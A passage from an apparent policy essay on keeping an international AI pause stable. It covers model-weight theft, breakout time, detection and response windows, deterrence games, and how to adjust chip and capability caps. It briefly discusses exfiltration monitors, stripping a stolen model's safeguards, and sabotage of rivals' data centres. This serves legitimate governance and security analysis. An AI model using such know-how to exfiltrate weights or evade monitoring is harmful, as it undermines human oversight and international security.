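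Suppose, for illustration, that a company faces a 30 per cent yearly risk of having its weights stolen by a determined state until it reaches the stronger level, and a 1 per cent yearly risk afterwards. If the strong defence is in place from the first day, the company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights for ten years. If the defence arrives after two years, the chance is 45 per cent, and even a perfect defence from then on would raise the chance only to 49 per cent. A company that had already done the slow preparatory work, and needed only the task force's six months to switch on SL5, would have a 76 per cent chance.

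Because of these lead times, most of the work has to be done before the agreement is signed. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the measures that need an early start, and Nevo proposes a national sprint towards SL5. Another RAND report, on how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, concludes that governments need capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties.

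Delays in securing weights would do more damage under MIRI's halt than under Plan A, because weights stolen in the first year of the halt would matter until it ended. Under Plan A, companies could train each new model behind better defences than the last while the ceiling was still rising. Security would matter most for the expert-level models of 2035, whose weights would have to stay secure for at least five years.

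Governments that could not wait for SL5 might keep their strongest weights offline until a secure site was ready, or postpone training new models at the cap. Otherwise they would have to calculate breakout time as if a determined rival already had the weights. In the running example, breakout to a nearby forbidden level would then take only two months.

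## Detection, response and the shrinking time to act

A breakout time of two months protects an agreement only if the other parties can detect a breach and stop it within two months. In general, an agreement needs

D + L < T

where D is the time the other parties take to detect a breach, L is the time they take to respond, and T is the breakout time. Suppose inspectors would need three months to notice the hidden cluster in the running example, and governments would need another four to act. Without a theft, the cluster takes 13 months to reach the nearby forbidden level, so the response comes with six months to spare. If the project starts from a stolen model and all of its training carries over, the response comes five months too late.

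The condition gets harder to meet as an agreement ages, even if everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause between two rival countries and calculates how much harder it gets. He measures the response window by how long a country that has halted would stay ahead of a rival that secretly kept going.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, a follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it brings a lot while the gap is wide and very little once it is narrow. If the leader halts and the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, the follower catches up after

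T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG / a

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, G is the gap when the leader halts, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The ratio u compares the two sources of progress at the moment of the halt.

In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. He takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project and uses them to calculate u, the follower's dependence on diffusion. The result is about 3.9, which means that four-fifths of the follower's progress came from the leader. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because the follower kept pace mostly by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, and the follower must rely on its own slow research for the last stretch.

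The full model adds growing compute. Each country's chips double every six months, and because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, its research capacity doubles every year. During a pause neither country builds a better model, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more of them. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year and 5.74 months if it started after two.

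A fixed standard for inspectors therefore becomes inadequate over time. Gan gives the example of a follower that starts cheating at month 12. If inspectors find the breach ten months later, they meet a one-year standard that was good enough on the first day, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

### What the parties would pay for monitoring

Faster detection can make up for a shorter window, but it costs money, and Gan asks how much two governments would willingly spend on it. In his model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both race and the cheater gets only 1.0.

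Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5, the payoff from cooperating. With a 12-month window, inspectors reach that chance if they take 31 months on average to find an ongoing breach, and with a shorter window they have to find it faster. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan's assumed cost of monitoring uses up that gain when the average time to a finding falls to 18 months. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, monitoring fast enough to deter cheating would therefore cost more than countries gain from cooperating.

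| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and voluntary cooperation ends then, although Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after month 18.9, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefit to each country.

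Several changes move the date:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Response takes one month instead of none | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

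Matched safety research changes both countries' payoffs but not the follower's catch-up time. It makes the pause itself safer, so both countries value cooperation more, are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. They can then accept a window of 5.44 months.

Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to act. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, relying only on its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost the two countries could not start an agreement at all. At half that cost they could, because the window they need falls to 3.45 months.

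Deterring a cheat takes less monitoring than stopping one. The governments in Gan settle for a 32 per cent chance of stopping a breakout, so an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate below 10 per cent on the first day would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the two countries would pay for. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe would probably want the stricter standard, and would need much cheaper monitoring or a much larger budget.

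### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are illustrative. He has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and he chose the cost of monitoring himself. The order of the effects is more believable than any of the dates. Compute growth shortens the window, and slow responses or costly inspections use it up sooner.

The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat, although in its own calibration an overtaken leader can still finish first. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and nobody reacts. It overtakes the leader after 12 months, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule with 64 times as many chips as it had when it stopped. Less than four months later, at month 39.6, it reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every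 field, before the follower does. In this calibration the window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it militarily.

Gan's assumption about compute growth deserves the most scepticism. The follower in the model is a whole country whose stock of research chips doubles every six months, in secret or not. A hidden cluster would grow far more slowly under an agreement that tracks new chips, and if it didn't grow at all, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. But the model has no separate term for better algorithms, which could shorten the window even for a cluster of fixed size.

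### Measuring the window after a theft

A thief who steals the leader's best weights has only matched a model that the agreement allows, and still has to build the one it forbids. Monitoring could therefore deter a breakout, although Gan's formula, taken literally, implies that it could not. Gan models the spread of knowledge only as gradual diffusion, whereas a theft closes the gap on the first day, so G is zero and the formula gives a catch-up time of zero.

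Gan runs into the same difficulty when two countries have equal capability, and in that case he replaces catch-up time with the time needed to gain a decisive lead. For an agreement with a cap, the natural end point for breakout time is the forbidden level. *AI Breakout Time*, the September essay that proposes defining a pause by its breakout time, also measures the distance to dangerous capabilities, regardless of which country is ahead.

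The calculation below takes that step, which Gan does not. It adapts the formula he uses for rivals without diffusion:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd) / κ]

Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity (ln 2 / 12 per month), and d is the month of the pause in which the breakout starts. Δ is the number of months the leader would have needed, at full speed from the start of the pause, to get from the permitted frontier to the forbidden level. κ is the thief's research capacity relative to the leader's, which is 0.131 for Gan's follower. A project with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would have that capacity, which means about 850,000 chips if the leader has 50 million. A large covert project in Plan A's scenario could plausibly have that many.

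| Distance to the forbidden level, in months of the leader's full speed | Start of the pause, no theft | Start of the pause, stolen model | Two years in, no theft | Two years in, stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the permitted frontier itself) | 12 months | 0 | 5.7 months | 0 |
| 1 | 15.5 months | 6.5 months | 7.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 6 | 28 months | 25 months | 13.5 months | 10 months |
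| 18 (AI that surpasses human scientists) | 48 months | 47 months | 27 months | 26 months |

If the forbidden level is just beyond the cap, theft removes more than half of the window at the start of the pause and nearly three-quarters of it two years later. If the level is far away, theft barely shortens the window, because a follower whose chips keep doubling does most of its work late and the months it saves are its least productive. But the hidden cluster in the running example saves 11 months whichever level it aims for, because it never gets more chips.

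These times already include the stolen model's help with research, since in Gan every country's research speeds up as its models improve. The times depend heavily on κ. A thief with as much compute as the leader would need 1, 6 and 18 months for the last three rows at the start of the pause, and 6.5 months for the last row after two years.

The last row also bears on whether the leader still finishes first. After a 36-month pause it does, finishing at month 39.6, while the thief finishes at month 47. If the pause lasted 60 months, an undetected thief would finish more than a year before the leader restarted, and so would a cheat who had stolen nothing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's planners argue that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, but those projects stand still during a pause.

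### A theft that nobody notices

When governments know about a theft, they can recalculate breakout time with the stolen model as the starting point, see that the window has shrunk, and decide whether to inspect more often or change the limits. If they don't know, they keep using the old starting point and base their decisions on a window that is too long by the size of the head start the theft provided.

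In the second row of the table, the parties think a cheat needs 15.5 months, so they set monitoring just high enough to deter one that takes that long, at one finding every 41 months on average. The thief actually needs 6.5 months. Inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of catching it in that time, but deterrence requires 32 per cent. With Gan's payoffs, cheating is now worth about 2.9 to the thief, against 2.5 for complying. The agreement therefore no longer deters the party with the stolen model, and the other parties have no reason to suspect it.

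If they had known, they would have found that a 6.5-month window needs slightly more monitoring than either country would pay for at Gan's prices. That would have been bad news, but they would have learned it while they could still renegotiate and before the thief had used the model, possibly years before.

Governments that always assumed their rival had the weights would never overestimate the window, but they would face tighter limits or heavier inspections because of a theft that may not have happened. They might also be quicker to restart their own programmes on a doubtful alarm. Gan's game leaves out false findings, which in practice would probably be among the main drawbacks of assuming the worst.

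Those who know of a theft may not tell others either. A company whose model is stolen has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that learns of the theft may want to protect its source.

One commenter on *Contain and Verify*, an online essay on the endgame of US–China competition, suggested that enough spying on both sides could create an uneasy balance, in which neither country gains a decisive lead and each knows more about what the other is doing. Spying does help with detection, since a spy who reads a rival's research plans learns whether the rival is cheating. The claim that it would create a balance is weaker under a cap, because if both sides copy each other's models, they become equally capable, and near-equal rivals have the least time to react.

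### Signs of theft and signs of use

Inspectors could notice a stolen model at two moments: when it leaves its owner's servers, and when the thief starts to work with it.

Theft of the weights offers an earlier warning than illicit development but leaves fainter evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposed security processor attached to AI chips, point out that taking a powerful model out of a protected system might require compromising only one device. Illicit development would take a large number of chips. They calculate that testing one finished device in a thousand at the factory would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single compromised device.

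The other way to catch the theft itself is to monitor the data leaving a model's servers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports tests of such monitors on series of 250 responses. A simple alarm that checked every response eventually went off on nearly every harmless series, so a company running one for years would probably learn to ignore it. A statistical method that accumulates evidence over time raised no false alarms, but how well it caught the more careful attackers depended on the model and how fast they leaked data.

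Using stolen weights is easier to detect than stealing them, because it takes chips, electricity and people. A covert project that trains a stronger model from a stolen one still needs a large cluster, and inspectors can look for it with the same methods they use to find other clusters. But starting from a stolen model shortens the training run, which gives inspectors less time to look.

Other uses of stolen weights leave much less evidence. A thief needs few chips to strip a model's safeguards and run a few copies. Storing the weights on a disconnected drive takes no chips and leaves no sign of use until the breakout begins. If a rival's product suddenly starts answering like the stolen model, that suggests theft, but distillation could produce the same resemblance.

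Evidence of theft and evidence of use allow different responses. A sign of theft lets the owner tighten security and other governments correct their estimates, but it does not recover the weights and may not identify who has them. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional variation on *AI 2027*, a theft is easy to detect but succeeds anyway. The White House tightens security at all three leading American companies while the Chinese company is already adapting the stolen model for release under a new name. A sign of use, such as an undeclared cluster, points to a place and usually to a government, so other states can act on it directly, but by then part of the breakout time has passed.

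### Why verification loses force near the goal

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), a game-theoretic study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, also finds a shrinking window, but through a different analysis. It models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

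Detection deters cheating in this game because the other state can punish the cheater in later periods. As both states come to believe that AGI is close, they expect few later periods, so the threat of punishment weakens. Only measures that would affect a state's position after AGI arrives could still deter cheating then, and Sytsma and Moon want governments to develop these while ordinary punishment still works.

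Gan's window closes because chips accumulate, and governments can compensate with more monitoring as long as they are willing to pay for it. In Sytsma and Moon's game, more monitoring near the end would not help, because a government that catches a cheater has little left to threaten the cheater with. Plan A's pause, which would hold AI at the level of the best human experts while the world's supply of chips grows, is exposed to both problems.

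A theft makes the second problem one-sided. Deterrence weakens when a state believes the goal is near, and a government that has secretly stolen the best permitted model may believe this much sooner than its rival does. The rival would go on relying on threats that no longer work.

Sytsma and Moon put most weight on domestic oversight, because a government that cannot see into its own AI industry cannot prove to others that it is complying. The same must hold for stolen weights, since a government that does not know which models its companies run cannot show that none of them is a stolen copy. Sytsma and Moon also find that fear of catastrophe deters some cheats, because they would suffer too, but not a state that simply wants to be first.

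Aarne and Petrie calculate how large an advantage a cheat can have before an agreement becomes unstable. Let U be the value of winning the race relative to cooperating, P the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first to cheat wins. Cheating has a lower expected value than cooperating as long as U × (1 − P) × W is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, W has to stay below 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the limit falls to 0.56.

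Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep W close to one-half, because the other side joins the race soon after the cheating begins. That fits two rivals who start level. A state that is behind has a lower W, which helps an agreement hold, but stealing the leader's model would remove much of that protection. They also doubt that trust would recover easily after a breach. When inspectors discover one secret data centre, everyone has to wonder whether there are others, though the cheat could try to rebuild confidence by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Trust would be harder to rebuild after a model theft, since the thief could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

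### How long a response takes

Gan's baseline sets the response time at zero, but a real government would have to confirm the finding, consult its allies, decide on a response, and carry it out.

The response in his model is to restart development, which makes sense only if restarting is better than continuing to wait, as it is with his chosen payoffs. He also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race that starts on the first day of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather let the other side cheat than race, and because the other side knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A government that believes the warnings about superintelligence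 might therefore be unwilling to carry out its most obvious response.

Sabotage is an alternative. Under a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would answer a rival's bid for dominance by disabling its AI projects, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that this threat isn't credible either. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, begins with a game that two countries play only once, in which both choose sabotage although cooperation would bring them the most growth. This result concerns what each side would prefer to do, whereas the essay is about whether sabotage could do enough damage. Sabotage is even less useful once weights have been copied, because destroying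 a data centre does not destroy copies held elsewhere.

The physical side of a response is easier to estimate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses data-centre building times to decide how much notice a country should give before it withdraws. He wants members to have time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that used to be far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit, and is starting to build a site for them. The shortest planned building time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

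Four months' notice of withdrawal is short by the standards of other treaties. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms (START) required six months, its 2010 successor three, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons requires 12. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study, four months falls at the 28th percentile. Finke acknowledges that building times could change, and says his reasoning assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent a build-up outside the agreement. Without that risk, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

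The same building times affect how quickly members could respond to a breach. A government might respond within weeks if it could switch existing data centres to training, but it would need at least four months if it had to build new ones first. Adding a four-month delay to Gan's model raises the catch-up time that an agreement needs from 6.89 months to 10.89, and cooperation would end around the fourth month of the pause. A 12-month delay would rule out cooperation from the start.

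In Finke's scenario, the outside state finishes its data centre after four months at the earliest and must then train a model up to the limit, which gives the members some extra time. Theft would remove that extra time, because a state with a stolen copy of the best permitted model could start training beyond the limit on the day the site opened. The members, having given notice when construction began, would be free to restart on the same day and from the same model.

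## Tightening the limits to restore breakout time after a theft

Governments that learn of a theft cannot get the weights back. Unless they raise the cap for everyone, they can only increase the time the thief still needs to reach the forbidden level. In the head-start formula, T = (E − c × W) / (S × A), they can reduce S, the speed at which a cheat can work, by limiting the chips anyone may hold. They can reduce W, the effective compute of the model a cheat starts from, by lowering the permitted level. They can't change E, the forbidden level, because it depends on the technology. A ban on research can stop A from rising but can't lower it, because people will still know the existing methods.

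### Fewer chips for the same distance

Starting from the stolen model, with full carry-over and fixed algorithms, the hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about two months to reach the nearby forbidden level and 22 months to reach the distant one. Halving the cluster always doubles the time if algorithms are fixed, so it would then need just over four months and 44 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, halving the cluster helps less, increasing the time to the distant level from 12 months to less than 18.

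Doubling also applies only to a training run whose method the team already knows. A project that still has to discover the method slows down less than proportionally when it loses chips, because its human and AI researchers keep working with the chips that remain. If Larsen's sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut extends to smaller cuts as a power law, halving the chips makes an intelligence explosion only about 1.7 times slower. Under Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the pace, the slowdown is even smaller. The next table shows, under each of the three assumptions, how small the hidden cluster would have to be to need as long as it did before the theft.

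| How speed depends on chips | Effect of halving the cluster | Chips that restore 13 months (nearby level) | Chips that restore 33 months (distant level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (a training run) | 2 times as long | 17,000 | 67,000 |
| Larsen's estimate | 1.7 times as long | 10,000 | 59,000 |
| Gan's assumption | 1.4 times as long | 2,800 | 44,000 |

Restoring breakout time is therefore very hard when the stolen model is close to the forbidden level. The thief has skipped five-sixths of the work, so other governments would have to take away at least five-sixths of its chips.

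A lower legal limit directly slows a government that breaks out openly with its declared data centres, but not one that uses a hidden cluster, which is already breaking the limit. To slow a hidden cluster, inspectors would have to find more of its chips. If they can find 98.5 per cent of the world's chips, as Plan A's planners expect, they would have to find 99.25 per cent to halve the undetected share.

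Reducing the number of chips a country may lawfully hold helps prevent it from training secretly on declared chips. Reaching the nearby level from scratch would take about 960 million chip-hours, or 3.9 per cent of what China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents could supply in a year. Auditors who could account for 99 per cent of the hours would rule that out. Finishing a stolen model takes only 160 million chip-hours, or 0.65 per cent, which would fit within the 1 per cent they missed. If China had half as many chips, the run would take 1.3 per cent of the available hours, and the same audit would rule it out.

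Tightening chip limits cannot offset better algorithms for long. At a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored sites would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three.

### Rules for adjusting the limits

The September essay that proposed defining a pause by its breakout time calls for destroying the newest weights first. Its author's "gut instinct" is that this should include at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. After that, the parties would tighten the limits in response to leaks. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, they would reduce the number of chips any one organisation may hold, because everyone would then have a more advanced starting point.

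If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge would lower the permitted level. In the author's toy example, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20 per cent more powerful than Model 7. A method that makes algorithms 20 per cent more efficient then becomes public. The authority should strongly consider having Model 8 destroyed and making Model 7 the new ceiling. The author concedes that efficiency and capability are not the same thing.

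The essay also describes a rough trade-off between chips and capability. A pause that permits GPT-6 and limits each organisation to N chips may have about the same breakout time as one that permits Fable 5.0, which the essay treats as weaker, and allows each organisation 2N chips. The essay does not calculate this, but by the formula it holds if the weaker model is twice as far from the forbidden level as the stronger one, for instance if the weaker model has covered 60 per cent of the path and the stronger one 80 per cent.

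The weaker model with 2N chips is safer than this suggests, for two reasons. First, if doubling the chips speeds a project up only 1.7-fold, the weaker model could have covered up to 66 per cent of the path without shortening the breakout time. Second, a weaker model is a worse AI researcher. If the research multiplier rises tenfold along the path, as in the earlier example, covering the last 40 per cent takes 2.6 times as long as covering the last 20. With both corrections, the weaker model could have covered about 70 per cent. For models at 60 and 80 per cent, 2N is therefore cautious, but nobody has measured where GPT-6 and Fable 5.0 lie on the path.

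The size of the right adjustment often depends on the forbidden level, which nobody knows. A leaked method that makes training 20 per cent more efficient shortens every breakout by the same factor, so cutting chips by a sixth makes up for it wherever the forbidden level is. Making up for the same leak by lowering the permitted level would reduce the best permitted model's effective compute by 4 per cent if the forbidden level is close to the permitted one, and by 40 per cent if it is far above. The proposed one-step retreat would be about right if the forbidden level took 1.8 times as much compute as the permitted model. If the leaked discovery were as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, no reduction in the permitted level would be enough in the running example, but cutting chips from 100,000 to 14,000 would be. Tighter chip limits therefore look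 like the better response to a leaked method, at least where governments can enforce them.

Tighter limits are less dependable once a model has leaked. If a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP escaped, halving the hidden cluster would restore the 22-month breakout time to the distant level. Nothing would restore the breakout time to the nearby level, because the leaked model would already be past it.

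Someone also needs the power to make these changes. Scher and colleagues' draft allows its thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and makes a technical body responsible for much of the detail. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax limits, but expects governments to be less willing to join because they would see it as a constraint on their sovereignty. A council that could order a company to delete its best model would presumably meet even more resistance.

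### What a lower permitted level cannot do

If a thief copies the best permitted model, the parties could respond by destroying every closed model stronger than the best open-weight one, which is worth 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the running example. A party without a copy would then need about 10 months to reach the nearby forbidden level, while the thief would still need two months.

The thief's model would also have about four times the effective compute of the best lawful one, a lead of roughly six and a half months at the pace of a race, and a freeze would preserve that lead. Companies and governments would lose the model they could have used to find and fix the weaknesses that the thief could attack with the stolen copy.

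Governments would also respond to a breakout more slowly if they planned to restart their own programmes, because they would first have to recreate the weights they had destroyed. That would take a developer with a million chips about 25 days, but one limited to 100,000 chips would need more than eight months. Tightening both limits at once could therefore leave the thief with no serious competitor. Keeping the withdrawn weights offline in a guarded site would avoid the delay, but they could still be stolen.

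There are still some reasons to lower the level. Deleting the weights prevents a second theft from their owner, and withdrawing the model stops rivals from distilling it. These benefits might justify lowering the level if the thief were a criminal group with few chips and governments mainly feared that a state would steal the same model next. They matter much less if the thief is that state or is willing to sell the weights to it.

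Neither limit stops a thief from running the model, which takes a few chips. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. For that reason, they want to halt development before anyone trains such a model.

### Holding back chips or algorithms

A government that relies on chip limits after a theft needs chips to be scarce. Plan A would make them abundant, because its lawful data centres would grow enormously while the parties slowed AI down mainly by restraining algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. He compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable buildings.

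By his reading of the plan's supplements, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He takes the planners to estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would therefore run 25 times faster and could be over in a couple of weeks. In 2040 it would run about 600 times faster and could be over in a day. Larsen's range for the same effect gives a speedup of 12 to 64 times for 2033.

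A breakout would draw on research as well as chips. Companies would have to publish their research, including techniques that the two governments then banned as too dangerous, and a cheat could start using all of those at once. Davidson also expects the number of projects capable of a fast breakout to grow through the 2030s, and each would have reason to fear that another might break out first.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the speeds, arguing that some steps take a fixed time. If a week passes between trying something and seeing the result, more compute can't shorten that week. The objection seems right about the figure of a single day, but it weakens the general point less, since an explosion that took two months instead of a year would still be much harder to stop.

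How much the extra speed matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson thinks it does little harm if a race would almost certainly end in extinction anyway. But Plan A might create a new danger if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any software-driven intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) describes the plan's safeguard against cheating as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one side cheated, the other could then destroy its compute.

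Davidson doubts that the threat of mutual destruction would deter cheating. The victim would also lose its own data centres and most of an economy built on them. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because both countries would keep their pre-deal chips in storage, out of each other's reach, and mutual destruction would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. A cheat could also copy out its new weights and algorithms shortly before the attack and start the race to rebuild with a lead.

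Davidson leans towards the reverse approach, in which the parties ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. If that turned out badly, they could still bring more chips into use, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Governments would face the same problem after a theft, because they could lower a chip limit on paper, but meeting it would mean demolishing working data centres.

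He acknowledges two drawbacks. The first is that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in internal numbers nobody can follow, and adding compute allows the large ones. The second is that software leaks to covert projects. He would limit the leaks with better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

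The planners prefer raising the frontier with more chips to raising it with better algorithms, mainly because algorithms leak. One of them wrote, in answer to a reader's worry about hidden chips, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". In the running example, if lawful developers raise the permitted frontier threefold by using three times the chips, the hidden cluster is no faster than before. If they instead make their algorithms three times as efficient and the methods get out, the thief's time from the stolen model to the distant level falls from 22 months to about seven. Another reply from the planners, in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, limits a covert project to about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, and that limit would not rise with the lawful stock.

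Even so, Plan A does not stop algorithms from spreading. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers notice a possible route to models that learn on the job from little data. Because all research is public, companies everywhere see it immediately, and according to the scenario it would greatly help any covert project. The parties could refuse to license the method in their own data centres, but that would not stop a hidden data centre, which operates without a licence.

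The choice depends on which kind of cheating the parties fear more. Stolen weights are most useful to a small hidden project, which gains from every published idea, and the planners have the stronger case against that kind of project. A government that seizes its own declared data centres gains little from theft, because it can already lawfully run models at the cap, and Davidson's criticism is hard to answer in that case. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A that limited compute would be worth working out, and says it would be easier to enforce.

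### Setting the cap as if the weights were already stolen

An agreement should lower its permitted level before a theft. The September essay in effect does this, because it measures breakout time from the best permitted model. Stealing that model would therefore not change the estimate. Only a leaked method or the leak of a model above the cap would change it.

With full carry-over and fixed algorithms, the strongest model the parties could safely permit has an effective compute of W = E − S × T, where T is the breakout time they want. The table gives W for a breakout time of two years.

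| Size of the hidden cluster | Strongest permitted model, nearby forbidden level | Strongest permitted model, distant forbidden level |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | none | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50,000 chips | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 25,000 chips | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 chips | 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

A cap of 1 × 10^26 FLOP would not help in practice, because a cheat can download an open-weight model worth more than twice that. So no cap gives two years of breakout time if the cheat has 50,000 hidden chips and the forbidden level is nearby. Inspectors would have to find more of the chips before a cap could give that much time.

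In the other cases the parties seem to give up little. With 25,000 hidden chips and a nearby forbidden level, they would lose about a third of the effective compute of today's best model, or two months of progress at racing pace. But they would have to choose a limit without knowing how far away the forbidden level was. If they prepared for a nearby level and it was actually distant, they would permit a model with only about a quarter of the compute that would have been safe. They would lose more than six months of progress, and under a freeze the loss would last as long as the agreement.

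Finke notes that broad limits forgo the benefits of AI, so most proposals plan for an end to the limits. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI might help with other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which grow while the world waits. On that view a delay eventually does more harm than good, though the blogger expects this to take decades. Plan A's estimate of what people would miss is extravagant, with growth from expert-level AI paying every American $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. thezvi finds the plan's economics too optimistic, but reports that the planners count on such payments to keep the public behind the deal. A low cap meant to protect the agreement could therefore weaken it by reducing those payments.

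Choosing fewer chips over a weaker model doesn't avoid the cost, since the same chips serve ordinary users.

A low cap on new training does not create this margin by itself if older, stronger models stay in use, as they would under MIRI's draft. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for training a new one. This limit restrains developers who comply, but the hidden cluster would exceed it in less than an hour. To plan as if the weights were stolen, the coalition would have to measure breakout time from the strongest surviving model and destroy that model if the time was too short.

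The parties could also keep the stricter cap only until they trusted each other's security, which would limit the lost benefits to the years before security was good. In Plan A's scenario, the two countries resume training stronger models in January 2030, once they are confident that they can protect the weights. Larsen says they could stay paused for longer if they lacked that confidence, though the plan depends to some extent on their eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Lifting the cap would be safe only for models trained afterwards, because good security in 2030 is no evidence that nobody copied the older weights in 2028.

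## Moving the permitted frontier forward together after a theft

After a theft, the parties could raise the permitted level by an agreed step. Lawful developers would then train a stronger model, and the stolen copy would fall behind, as it would have within months in a race. Lowering the permitted level would instead leave the thief with a better model than anyone may lawfully use.

Raising the cap would not slow the thief. In the running example, the hidden cluster needs about 22 months to get from the stolen model to the distant forbidden level either way. But if the parties doubled the cap, the cluster would have to train for 11 months just to match the new lawful model. During that time, defenders would have better tools than the thief for repairing software and looking for hidden clusters. Governments that planned to answer a breakout by restarting their own programmes would also start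 closer to the distant level. A developer with a million chips would need about a month to reach it from the doubled cap, compared with just over two months from the old one.

### How large a step can be

The same thief, or another one, might steal the new model too. The parties therefore need a cap from which a breakout would still take longer than the response. If all of the stolen training carries over, the highest such cap, W′, satisfies

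W′ < E − S × A × (D + L)

In the earlier example, detection and response (D + L) took seven months. The cluster does about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the cap could rise to just under 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 2.4 times its present level.

The next table gives the largest step for the distant forbidden level, as a multiple of the present cap. The middle column assumes that the stolen model doubles the cluster's effective speed by helping with research. "None" means that even the present cap is too high.

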